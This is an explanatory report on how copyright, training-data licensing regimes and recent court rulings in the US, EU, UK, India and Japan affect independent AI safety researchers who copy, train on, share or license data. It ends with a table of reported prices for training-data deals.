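# How training-data licensing rules would affect who can do independent AI safety research

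## What is a training-data licence, and what does independent safety research need?

A training-data licence is permission to copy a work for training an AI model. Models learn from very large collections of text, images and code, much of it under copyright, and governments and courts are now deciding when developers need permission to use it and whether they must pay. The debate is mostly about the companies that build the largest models and the authors, publishers and artists whose work they copy. But the same rules apply to people outside these companies who study whether AI systems are safe, and whose work includes training models and showing others what data they used.

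A university group might want to train a small language model from scratch to learn how a model picks up some harmful behaviour, and to publish the training data so that other groups can repeat the experiment. If a new law required a licence for every work in that data, the group's computing costs would stay the same, but it would have to find out who owns each document, contact the owner, agree terms and keep a record of the agreement. Even a small language model usually trains on billions of words from millions of documents, so these transaction costs may well exceed the licence fees.

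The group would also struggle to tell which documents need a licence. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) explains that software can easily find a link on a web page to a Creative Commons licence, a standard form that lets anyone reuse a work, but no automated method can tell which item on the page the licence covers. The licence may apply only to a borrowed photograph in an article whose author has reserved all rights.

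### Where copying happens

Copyright gives an owner control over particular acts, such as copying a work or making it available to the public. It protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas expressed. The permissions the group needs therefore depend on what it does at each stage of the project. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* (May 2025) describe these stages in detail.

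The group first collects web pages, either by downloading them itself or by taking them from an existing archive such as Common Crawl, and both methods involve making copies. The U.S. Copyright Office treats the copying as complete even if the group deletes the copies after training.

Storing and cleaning the data creates more copies. The group removes duplicates and low-quality pages, strips out menus and "next" buttons, converts formats and merges collections. The Pile, a public dataset used to train several language models, combines 22 collections and deliberately repeats material from some of them, including Wikipedia.

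Training involves another copy on fast storage, which feeds the works to the model in batches. Under US law, whether the short-lived data in memory counts as a copy depends on how long it lasts. One appeals court found no infringing copy in a buffer that held each piece of a broadcast for no more than 1.2 seconds. This question seldom affects the outcome, because the earlier stages have already produced undisputed copies.

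Publishing the dataset is a separate act, because the group is now passing other people's works to the public. According to the UK government, exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data, typically permit copying but not publication. Some dataset builders avoid publishing the works by releasing instructions for obtaining them. LAION, a well-known image dataset, consists of captions and web addresses, and Google originally released its text dataset C4 as code for rebuilding the collection. Anyone who follows such instructions still has to download the works, and so makes their own copies. Pages also change or disappear, so a rebuilt dataset may not match the one the first group used.

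The weights, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, are harder to classify. They do not store works as a database does. According to one comment to the U.S. Copyright Office, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while its training images take up roughly 80,000 gigabytes. But models memorise some works. Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", an image model produced a near-identical copy of a portrait from its training data. The office concludes that copying weights can infringe copyright if they retain a substantial part of a protected work, even if the person copying them took no part in the training. Courts have so far reached different results on different models.

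Finally, if the finished model's output reproduces a substantial part of a work, the person who asked for it and the model's provider may both be liable.

A licence could in principle cover all these acts. In practice, a training licence grants the right to copy works for processing and training, and the UK government notes that it typically adds conditions, such as limits on what the trained model may do or duties to credit sources, report use and submit to audits. These terms suit a company that keeps its data private and sells access to its model, but they are a poor fit for the university group, which wants to share the works publicly and cannot easily enforce limits on how the model is used once anyone can download the weights. Even a free training licence might not allow the group to publish its data.

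The group also cannot solve the problem by putting a permissive licence on the dataset as a whole. Baack and colleagues explain that whoever compiles a dataset may own rights in its arrangement but does not gain the right to relicense the works in it. They report that many people think Dolma, a large public text dataset, is openly licensed because the dataset as a whole has an open licence, although the texts in it do not.

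### Five kinds of regime

A licensing regime is a set of rules for when a developer must get permission or pay to train on someone's material, and how to do so. There are five kinds, listed here from loosest to strictest for a commercial developer.

Under free use, anyone may copy works they can lawfully access for training, and owners cannot object. Singapore's exception comes close to this. Many US developers argue that fair use, a defence that courts judge case by case, has much the same effect. The university group could collect works and train on them without asking permission, but free use for training would not settle whether it could publish the data.

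An opt-out regime permits training unless the rights holder has reserved the work. The EU has such a rule for general purposes. Under it, the group has to detect reservations and leave those works out. Baack and colleagues observe that if owners may withdraw works at any time, the dataset cannot stay verifiably identical from year to year. Two groups that think they trained on the same data may then have used different versions, which matters more to scientists than to companies.

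A research-only exception allows copying for research and leaves commercial training to other rules. The UK's exception requires a non-commercial purpose, while the EU's depends on the type of institution. According to *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025), the EU exception covers research organisations with a non-profit or public-service mission, as well as libraries, museums and archives. Owners cannot override the EU exception by contract, and researchers may keep their copies to verify results. A university easily qualifies, but a researcher working alone may not.

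Statutory and collective licences replace many negotiations with one payment. Under a statutory licence, the law grants permission to every qualifying user for a set fee, and the owner cannot refuse. An Indian government working paper proposed this for AI training in December 2025. Under a collective licence, a body representing many rights holders sells access to all their works together. With either licence, a research group would not have to search for owners, and the fee would be the main obstacle. The Indian proposal ties royalties to the commercialisation of an AI system, so a group that sold nothing might not have to pay.

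The strictest kind is individually negotiated opt-in, in which nobody may train on a work without its owner's agreement, and each owner may set a price or refuse. The group in the example faces this regime if no collective body can license the works on its list. In the UK consultation that closed in February 2025, 81% of respondents preferred requiring a licence in every case. Most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters, so the figure reflects the strength of organised opinion more than public opinion.

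The order of the scale depends on who is using the data. A research-only exception does little to help a company, while an opt-out rule helps it a great deal. A university may prefer the research exception, because opt-outs that stop a company do not necessarily stop a university. Legislators can also combine the kinds of rule, as the EU did by adopting both a research exception and an opt-out rule.

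### Terms of service, robots.txt and privacy

Permission to use a copyrighted work comes from its owner or from the law. A researcher who collects data from the web also faces three other kinds of restriction, and complying with one does not mean complying with the rest.

Terms of service are a contract between a website and its visitors. They can restrict the use of material that copyright no longer protects. Libraries and Google have scanned many books whose copyright has expired, but Baack and colleagues report that organisations that want the scans often have to sign agreements limiting their use. Under Reddit's terms, users license their posts to the platform, which has made deals allowing Google and OpenAI to train on them. Because the text and data mining (TDM) exceptions in UK and EU law require lawful access, the terms of a subscription can also affect who may use those exceptions.

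The file called robots.txt sits at the root of a website and lists which parts of the site crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, may visit. Under its technical standard, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, crawlers are "requested to honor" these rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a richer system, robots.txt currently cannot state a price or a licence, or separate training from search indexing. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (October 2026) proposes an entry that would refuse AI training to all crawlers at once. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to support it by 2027, but Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) points out that the proposal has no formal status as a standard.

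The legal effect of robots.txt depends on the regime. Under an opt-out rule, an entry in the file may itself reserve the owner's rights. Elsewhere it is closer to a request, although *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) argues that in the United States its terms can become part of an implied copyright licence. Whatever the file's legal effect, publishers who want to keep out commercial crawlers often shut out archive and research crawlers too, because the file does not distinguish between them. Researchers may also receive conflicting instructions. *terms.txt* cites findings that terms of service restricted 45% of C4, and that these terms often contradicted the same sites' robots.txt files.

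Consent under privacy law comes from the person the data describes, who is not always its author. The writer of a memoir can license the text but cannot consent for a former neighbour whose illness it describes. A research group with a copyright licence for every text in a dataset may still have no right to process some of the personal data in it.

### Who the researchers are, and what they need to reach

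Independent safety research is the study of AI risks and safeguards by people the model's developer neither employs nor directs, including academics, staff of nonprofits and public institutes, and individuals working alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for paid auditors, with mandatory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Independent researchers may still rely heavily on the developer. The paper notes that when outsiders work with non-public information, the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and whether the results are published.

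The work these people do requires different kinds of access to a model.

| Level of access | Example of safety work | Does the researcher copy training works? |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a model | Testing whether it will help a user plan a cyberattack | No |
| Downloading its weights | Examining its internal activity for a hidden back door | No, unless the weights contain memorised works |
| Seeing the training data | Matching a suspicious output to the portrait or text that the model memorised | Yes, unless the researcher can search the data where it is held |
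| Retraining | Removing one kind of document, training again and checking whether a harmful behaviour disappears | Yes, usually the whole dataset |

Writers on AI evaluation often distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they disagree about where training data belongs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for full access to a model's internal calculations, which an evaluator could have without seeing any training data. For licensing, whether access includes training data matters more than any other distinction between these levels.

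Only the last two levels involve training data directly. A researcher who queries a model or studies its weights normally copies none of the works it was trained on, so a licensing rule affects them indirectly, by changing which models exist, which of them developers release, and on what conditions. A researcher who wants to inspect the data or train on an altered version of it needs the works themselves. To let others repeat the experiment, the researcher also needs a lawful way to share those works.

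## When does training need permission today, and what may researchers do without it?

A researcher needs permission to copy other people's works for training unless an exception applies in the country where the copying happens. The United States relies on fair use, which courts apply only after the copying has happened. The EU, the UK and Japan have specific statutory exceptions, and Indian courts are deciding whether an older exception for research covers AI training. Most rulings so far concern companies, so applying them to a university or a nonprofit requires some inference.

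### The United States

US courts weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. No single factor is decisive, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In*. Under the first factor, a court asks whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work rather than just replacing it. Copying from factual works is easier to defend than copying from novels. Copying whole works usually counts against the defendant, although courts have accepted it where the purpose required it.

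Licensing matters mainly to the fourth factor, market effect. If owners sell licences for some use, anyone who makes that use without paying deprives them of a fee. But an owner could charge for any use, so if courts treated every unpaid fee as harm, no copying would ever be fair. Courts therefore count only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. This test comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). A scientist at the oil company had photocopied eight articles from a chemistry journal to keep on file. The appeals court held that this was not fair use, partly because Texaco could have bought a licence from the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells permission to photocopy on behalf of many publishers.

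The same reasoning could affect AI research. When a publisher sells training data to an AI company, the sale is evidence that a market for training licences exists. The publisher can then cite that market when it sues someone who trained without a licence, even a research group that could never have afforded one. The U.S. Copyright Office argued in its 2025 report that market harm should count against unlicensed training if licences are available or likely to become available for that type of work, but that there is no market to harm if the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable.

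In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training on copyrighted books needs permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its model, Claude. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and put them in a permanent digital library. Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use because it was highly transformative and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use because each file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for. However, he ruled that building a library from pirated books was not fair use. Alsup also held that copyright law does not entitle authors to a market for training licences. Anthropic later settled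 the piracy claims, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

The piracy ruling matters to open research because Anthropic's first pirated collection, a file of nearly 200,000 books called Books3, was also part of the Pile. If other courts follow Alsup, a group that downloads such a file today cannot count on its research purpose to excuse the download.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the Llama models, which Meta had trained partly on books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative and that lost training fees do not count as harm. Unlike Alsup, he concluded that unlicensed training will often be illegal because of what he called market dilution. A model that can produce endless novels and biographies may flood the market and reduce sales of books written by people, even if it never repeats a sentence from them.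 Meta won because the authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution, and the ruling covers only those thirteen authors.

Market dilution is a weak argument against most safety research. Nobody would buy the text produced by a small language model trained to study how a harmful behaviour develops. The argument is stronger against a group that releases an open-weight model good enough to write saleable books, since anyone could then use the model to write them, whatever the group's purpose.

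### What the ROSS ruling decided

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, whose territory includes Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos as training data. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, which the writer rated by how well they answered it. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A headnote is an editor's short summary of one point of law in an opinion. The district court found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

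The appeals court agreed that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judge explained that ROSS's system was "not a generative AI" because it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. ROSS's aim of competing directly with Westlaw and its use of the headnotes for a highly similar purpose counted against it. ROSS had run advertisements comparing the two products, and some law firms had switched.

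Short summaries can make the decision look broader than this. Hollich's *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a presentation for the nonprofit Creative Commons, lists the *Bartz* outcome as "Training is fair use" and the ROSS outcome as "Training is not fair use". The two products and their relation to the copied works were very different, but these labels make it look as if two courts gave opposite answers to one question. Before the ruling, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed the main differences from the Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI cases: ROSS's AI was not generative, the headnotes involved relatively little creativity, and ROSS competed more directly with the copyright owner.

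The case also concerned licensing markets. Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) recounts that the district judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first refused to decide fair use without a trial. But in February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), Bibas held that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used its data to train its own tools, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". The two California judges rejected that kind of reasoning four months later.

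The Third Circuit affirmed Bibas's order. In summarising its holding, the court relied on ROSS's competing purpose and did not mention a market for training licences. It also noted that Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train its own AI search function, so the company's interest in them as training data was more than hypothetical. But an appeals court can uphold an order without adopting all the reasons behind it, so the outcome does not by itself establish that owners can charge for every kind of training.

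Lawyers disagree about how far the decision will reach. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the decision threatens the companies now being sued. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger matters here because headnotes often closely follow the judge's own language.

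Under ROSS, the clearest risk for safety researchers is in competing with the owner of their training data. Suppose a company sells a filter that detects dangerous requests, and a rival trains its own filter on the company's labelled examples. The rival is in much the same position as ROSS, even if its filter never shows anyone the examples. A university lab that trains on the same examples to find out why filters fail, and sells nothing, has a much better argument that it doesn't need permission.

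### How US law treats research institutions

An older decision, *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), is closer to a university's position than the cases involving Anthropic, Meta and ROSS, none of which was a research institution. A group of universities had let Google scan millions of library books and had made the text searchable, showing users only the page numbers on which a term appeared. The appeals court held that this was fair use, even though the libraries had copied every book whole. The case did not involve a model that can generate text, but it supports large-scale copying for analysis.

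The U.S. Copyright Office places uses of training data on a spectrum. Non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the resulting model does not reproduce portions of the works it was trained on. Copying from pirate sources to produce competing content is unlikely to be fair use when licences are reasonably available. A safety group that trains a model and publishes its findings is near the favourable end, but less so if it also releases a capable model that companies can use commercially.

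Universities also risk less if their copying turns out to be infringement. For works registered in time, a US court can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For a dataset of a million documents, even the minimum could bankrupt a small organisation. However, a court must waive statutory damages if staff of a nonprofit educational institution, library or archive had reasonable grounds to believe that their copying was fair use. The waiver does not protect individuals or independent safety institutes outside these categories. It also covers only making copies, so a university that publishes a dataset could still owe statutory damages. State universities have further protection because, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), copyright owners generally cannot sue a state for damages.

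### The European Union

The EU's research exception and its opt-out rule for text and data mining (TDM) are Articles 3 and 4 of its 2019 copyright directive.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| For what purpose? | Scientific research | Any purpose, including commercial use |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes, by machine-readable means for material online |
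| Can a contract forbid the mining? | No | Yes |
| How long may users keep copies? | As long as research requires, including to verify results, if they store them securely | As long as the mining requires |

Both articles require lawful access, and neither gives a general right to publish the copies.

Under the directive, a research organisation's primary goal must be scientific research or education that includes research. It must also operate on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research, or serve a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. An organisation does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. According to the directive's preamble, research organisations can still rely on Article 3 when they partner with private companies, and may use those partners' tools to do the mining.

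German courts have applied these rules to the creation of a training dataset. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit that makes image datasets, for downloading one of his photographs from the website of a stock agency whose terms forbade automated downloading. LAION had checked that the image matched its caption, then listed the image's web address and caption in a public dataset of 5.85 billion entries. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under Germany's version of Article 3. It held that compiling a dataset can count as scientific research even though the research that uses it comes later, and that the purpose was non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away. AI companies' commercial use of the dataset did not change this, and Kneschke had not shown that any company controlled LAION. In December 2025 a higher court in Hamburg upheld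 the result. It also accepted Germany's version of Article 4 as a defence, because the agency had stated its opt-out in ordinary prose, which did not count as machine-readable by the technical standards of 2021.

The case is the most useful European precedent for independent groups, but its scope is narrow. LAION had not trained a model on the photograph and had published a link to the image rather than the image, so the courts did not decide whether a nonprofit may train a generative model under Article 3 or distribute a dataset of complete works.

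The EU's highest court is now considering whether training counts as TDM. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it declare both training questions inadmissible, according to the court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He said there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on the company's articles. He also said that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is the use that the press publishers' right covers.

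Szpunar nevertheless answered the questions for the sake of completeness, and concluded that the TDM exception generally permits training on protected works. In the introduction to his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. He accepts that training involves copying, and applies the three-step test, under which an exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. The exception might fail the second step if selling training licences were part of a work's normal exploitation, much as a licensing market can defeat fair use in the United States, but Szpunar finds no such conflict.

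Other scholars reject this reading. Stober and Dornis argue that generative training differs fundamentally from TDM because the model learns from the expression in a work as well as from the information it contains. The directive uses a single definition of TDM for both exceptions, so if the court agreed with them, universities could not rely on Article 3 to train language models, and companies could not rely on Article 4. Most advocates of this narrow reading are concerned with commercial developers, but universities would probably need a separate exception.

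Szpunar's opinion does not bind the court. The judges began deliberating after he delivered it and will give their judgment later. If they follow his advice on admissibility, they may leave the training issue undecided.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, that the lyrics stored in a model were themselves copies, and that the TDM exception did not cover those copies. On this view, distributing the weights of a lawfully trained model can still infringe copyright if the model has memorised works. The ruling concerned a commercial service, but its reasoning about storage does not depend on who owns the model.

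### The United Kingdom

UK law has a text and data mining exception for research but no general one for companies. Since 2014, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. A contract cannot override this right. Because the exception depends on the purpose of the research rather than the type of institution, an individual working at home can use it, but a university cannot use it for a commercial project. Copies must include an acknowledgement of the source unless this is impractical, as it often is for millions of web pages.

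A researcher who makes a copy under the exception infringes copyright by passing it to anyone else without the owner's permission or by using it for another purpose. A London lab could analyse a million articles but could not send them to a colleague in Manchester who wanted to check the result, so the colleague would have to obtain them again.

The statute does not specify whether "computational analysis" includes training a generative model. A lab that trains a model to study its internal workings can reasonably argue that it does. The argument is weaker if the lab aims to produce a useful model for others, because the exception covers copying for research, not for building a product.

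In December 2024, the UK government opened a consultation in which it favoured an exception, similar to Article 4, that would allow training for any purpose, including commercial use, unless owners opted out. After heavy opposition, it dropped this preference in its March 2026 report without adopting another option. Existing law therefore still applies, and a company that trains in the UK on protected works generally needs a licence.

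UK law is less clear about models trained elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main training claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the argument that the model was itself an infringing copy, because its weights did not store copies of Getty's images. This differs from the Munich ruling and affects anyone who releases weights in both countries, because a German court may decide that a model contains copies of its training data even if a British court decides that it does not.

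### India and Japan

On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court gave India's first ruling on AI training, refusing the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. ANI claimed that OpenAI had copied its articles for training and that ChatGPT reproduced them. OpenAI relied on fair dealing for research, as LiveLaw reports in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, Justice Amit Bansal found that temporarily storing the articles during training fell within ANI's right to control copying, but that section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act protected it as fair dealing.

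Bansal thus applied a research exception to a commercial company, partly because of the lack of harm. The Decoder reports in *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* that the judge found that OpenAI and ANI worked in different sectors and that language models benefit education, research and accessibility. The articles that ANI offered as evidence of copied outputs had appeared after OpenAI trained the models in question.

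The findings are provisional, and Intepat notes that the court said they have no bearing on the final outcome. They concern publicly available works, according to BananaIP's *AI Training, Copyright and Fair Dealing*, and storage that the court treated as temporary. A research group that keeps its dataset so that others can check its work would be storing the works for longer. Section 52(1)(a) also excludes computer programs, which would be a problem for anyone training on code. Several industry bodies, including the Federation of Indian Publishers, have applied to join the suit, as CMS records in *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. The final judgment could still go against OpenAI, and the government's proposed mandatory licence could replace the exception altogether.

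Since 2019, Japan's copyright law has allowed anyone, including companies, to copy works for data analysis if the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings the works express. The exception does not cover copying that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, such as copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

### Lawful access and digital locks

The EU and UK exceptions require the researcher to have lawful access to the material. This is usually easy to show for a web page that anyone can read, but a subscription journal requires a subscription, which researchers normally get through an employer. Unaffiliated researchers are therefore at a disadvantage even where the exception applies equally to everyone. In the UK, for example, a retired engineer has the same right to analyse a journal as a university does, but the university has already paid for access.

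US law does not expressly require lawful access for fair use, and the two California judges treated piracy differently. Alsup considered Anthropic's pirated library separately from the later training and ruled that the library was not fair use. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for, and ruled that the downloads were fair use on the evidence before him. Researchers who buy or borrow lawful copies avoid this disagreement. Contracts are a bigger obstacle in the US than in Europe, because American courts often enforce terms that forbid mining even where copyright law would allow it. Thomson Reuters, for instance, sued ROSS for interference with a contract as well as for copyright infringement.

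Many e-books and films have digital locks that can prevent even a lawful buyer from copying them. US law generally forbids breaking these locks, even for a fair use. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and since 2021 one of these has allowed academics to break locks on e-books and films for text and data mining. The current version runs from October 2024 to October 2027.

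The exemption is narrow. Only researchers who work for a nonprofit institution of higher education, and students or IT employees acting on their instructions, may use it. The institution must own the copy or hold a licence with no time limit, which rules out material it only rents by subscription. The project must be for scholarly research or teaching. Researchers may look at the text or film only to verify their findings, and the institution must protect the collection with strong security. Since 2024, researchers from other universities have been able to use a collection for their own projects through a secure connection, but the institution cannot publish the collection. The exemption covers films on disc or sold as downloads, but not streaming services or computer programs.

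Independent safety nonprofits, companies and individuals benefit from this exemption only if they work through a university. The exemption removes liability only for breaking the digital lock, and doesn't settle whether the copying is fair use.

In the same 2024 proceeding, researchers asked for an exemption that would let them bypass the safeguards of generative AI systems to test for bias and other harmful outputs. The Copyright Office recommended against it, concluding that the obstacles they described came mainly from the companies' control over accounts and access rather than from the ban on breaking digital locks.

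In the EU, qualifying for a mining exception does not let researchers break a file's digital lock themselves. Owners must give people who qualify a way to use the exception, and governments must step in if owners don't. A researcher may therefore have a right to a locked file's contents but still have to wait for someone else to unlock it.

### Four researchers under these rules

Suppose four researchers each want to train a small language model on a million web pages that anyone can read. None has a licence, and some of the pages carry an opt-out. The first is a university lab, the second an independent nonprofit that mainly does safety research, the third a company that evaluates models for paying clients, and the fourth an unpaid individual with no institution. The table gives the likely answers under EU, UK and US law. "Probably" marks points where the law favours one answer but no court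 has ruled on similar facts.

| | University lab | Independent nonprofit | For-profit evaluator | Unaffiliated individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy the pages?** | EU: yes, including pages with an opt-out. UK: yes, if non-commercial. US: probably. | EU: same as a university, unless a company controls it and gets its results first. UK: yes, if non-commercial. US: probably, but with greater exposure to damages. | EU: only pages without an opt-out. UK: no, for paid work. US: uncertain. | EU: only pages without an opt-out in most countries; Germany is more generous. UK: yes, if non-commercial. US: probably, but with greater exposure to damages. |
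| **Train on them?** | EU: yes, if training counts as TDM. UK and US: probably. | Same as a university. | EU: yes, for pages without an opt-out, if training counts as TDM. UK: no, for paid work. US: uncertain. | EU: yes, for the pages the individual may copy, if training counts as TDM. UK and US: probably. |
| **Share the dataset?** | EU: not publicly; Germany allows limited sharing for joint research and checking. UK: no. US: uncertain. | Same as a university. | EU and UK: no. US: uncertain, and harder to defend. | EU: not publicly; Germany allows the same limited sharing. UK: no. US: uncertain. |
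| **Release the weights?** | Probably, if the model has not memorised works. | Same as a university. | Probably, if the training was lawful and the model has not memorised works. | Same as a university. |
| **Work with a company?** | EU: yes, unless the company controls the lab and gets its results first. UK: only if the research stays non-commercial. US: yes, but commercial benefit weakens fair use. | Same as a university, though dependence on one funder may raise the question of control. | EU: yes, under Article 4. UK: needs a licence for the training data. US: yes, but the work is commercial. | EU: yes, under Article 4; Germany's research exception requires a non-commercial purpose. UK and US: same as a university. |

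A nonprofit does not automatically qualify for the EU's research exception. A group that mainly campaigns for AI regulation and has a small technical team may not qualify, because research is not its primary goal. It would then have to respect opt-outs, as companies do. An evaluation company that charges for its work might qualify if it reinvests all its profits in research, but few ordinary companies could make that commitment to their investors.

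The EU directive does not list individuals among those who can use Article 3, but Germany's national law includes them if their purpose is non-commercial. German law also lets researchers with non-commercial purposes share copies with a defined group for joint research, and with individual outsiders who want to check the quality of the work, until the research or the checking ends. This would allow the kind of replication that UK law prevents, but a group still could not post its dataset online for anyone to use.

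Safety researchers often work with AI companies because the companies have the strongest models and much of the money. Under EU law, a lab that shows a developer its findings before publication loses the research exception only if the developer also has decisive influence over the lab. US law is less clear, and the Copyright Office has noted the concern that companies may use nonprofit researchers to assemble datasets that the companies then exploit commercially. A court that wants to prevent this may look harder at who paid for a dataset and who later trained on it, which could also affect labs that accept company funding for genuine safety work.

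The for-profit evaluator is in the worst position, especially in the UK. This matters less than it appears from the table if the evaluator only queries a client's model or examines its weights. It is a serious problem if the evaluator needs to train its own comparison model, for instance to find out whether a dangerous ability came from a particular part of the data. A university lab could run the same experiment without a licence, but under section 29A it could not run it for the evaluator as a commercial service.

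## What do developers pay for training data now?

A stock image can cost as little as two cents, while Google reportedly agreed to pay about $60 million a year for access to Reddit's posts. Reported prices cover only a small part of the market, because buyers and sellers rarely publish their contracts. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a count by the trade newsletter Media and the Machine, lists 91 public deals since January 2023 and quotes a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one.

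Estimates of the whole market are even less reliable. Quartz cites one research firm that valued the AI training dataset market at $3.59 billion in 2025, and another that valued its licensing segment alone at $4.8 billion. A segment can't be worth more than the market it belongs to, so the two firms must be measuring different things.

The best evidence is what listed companies tell their investors. Most other figures come from journalists, who often quote unnamed people who know the terms. The table combines these sources with *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026), which lists 24 deals compiled from announcements, filings and press reports. Kazlauskas runs Vana, which pools and sells people's personal data, and so has a commercial interest in this market.

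| Seller and buyer | Value | Term | What the buyer gets | Exclusive? | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | 5 years | Current and archived journalism | Listed as exclusive, but see below | Press report |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | At least 3 years | New articles for answering users, archives for training | Apparently not | Press report |
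| Reddit and several buyers, January 2024 | $203 million in total | 2 to 3 years | Access to users' posts, including for training | No | Company filing |
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Undisclosed | Continuous feed for search, display and training | No | Press report |
| Reddit and OpenAI, 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Continuous feed for ChatGPT and new products | No | None |
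| Shutterstock and large technology companies | $25 million to $50 million per deal | Several years; 6 for OpenAI | Images, video and their descriptions | No | Finance chief's remark, in the press |
| Wiley and undisclosed buyers | $23 million, then $21 million | Limited, length undisclosed | Academic and scientific content | No | Company filing for the first, press report for the second |
| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | $10 million at first | Undisclosed | Academic journals and textbooks | No | Press report |
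| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per title | 3 years | Nonfiction books whose authors agree | No | Report by the Authors Guild |

The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported the prices of News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta. The OpenAI deal, at $250 million over five years, comes to about $50 million a year. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list it as exclusive and say that exclusivity raised its price. But News Corp later sold similar rights to Meta, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so any exclusivity must be narrow. Meta's price was up to $50 million a year, according to the *Journal* report quoted by Roush (2026) in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*. News Corp and Meta confirmed a multi-year deal but would not share its terms, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*.

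Reddit's training-data deals are the best documented. Before going public in 2024, the company disclosed contracts worth $203 million and expected at least $66.4 million from them that year (Or, 2024, *Reddit aims to raise up to $748 million in high-profile IPO*). Reuters reported that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, as 404 Media notes. If the Google deal is one of these contracts and lasts three years, it accounts for $180 million of the total.

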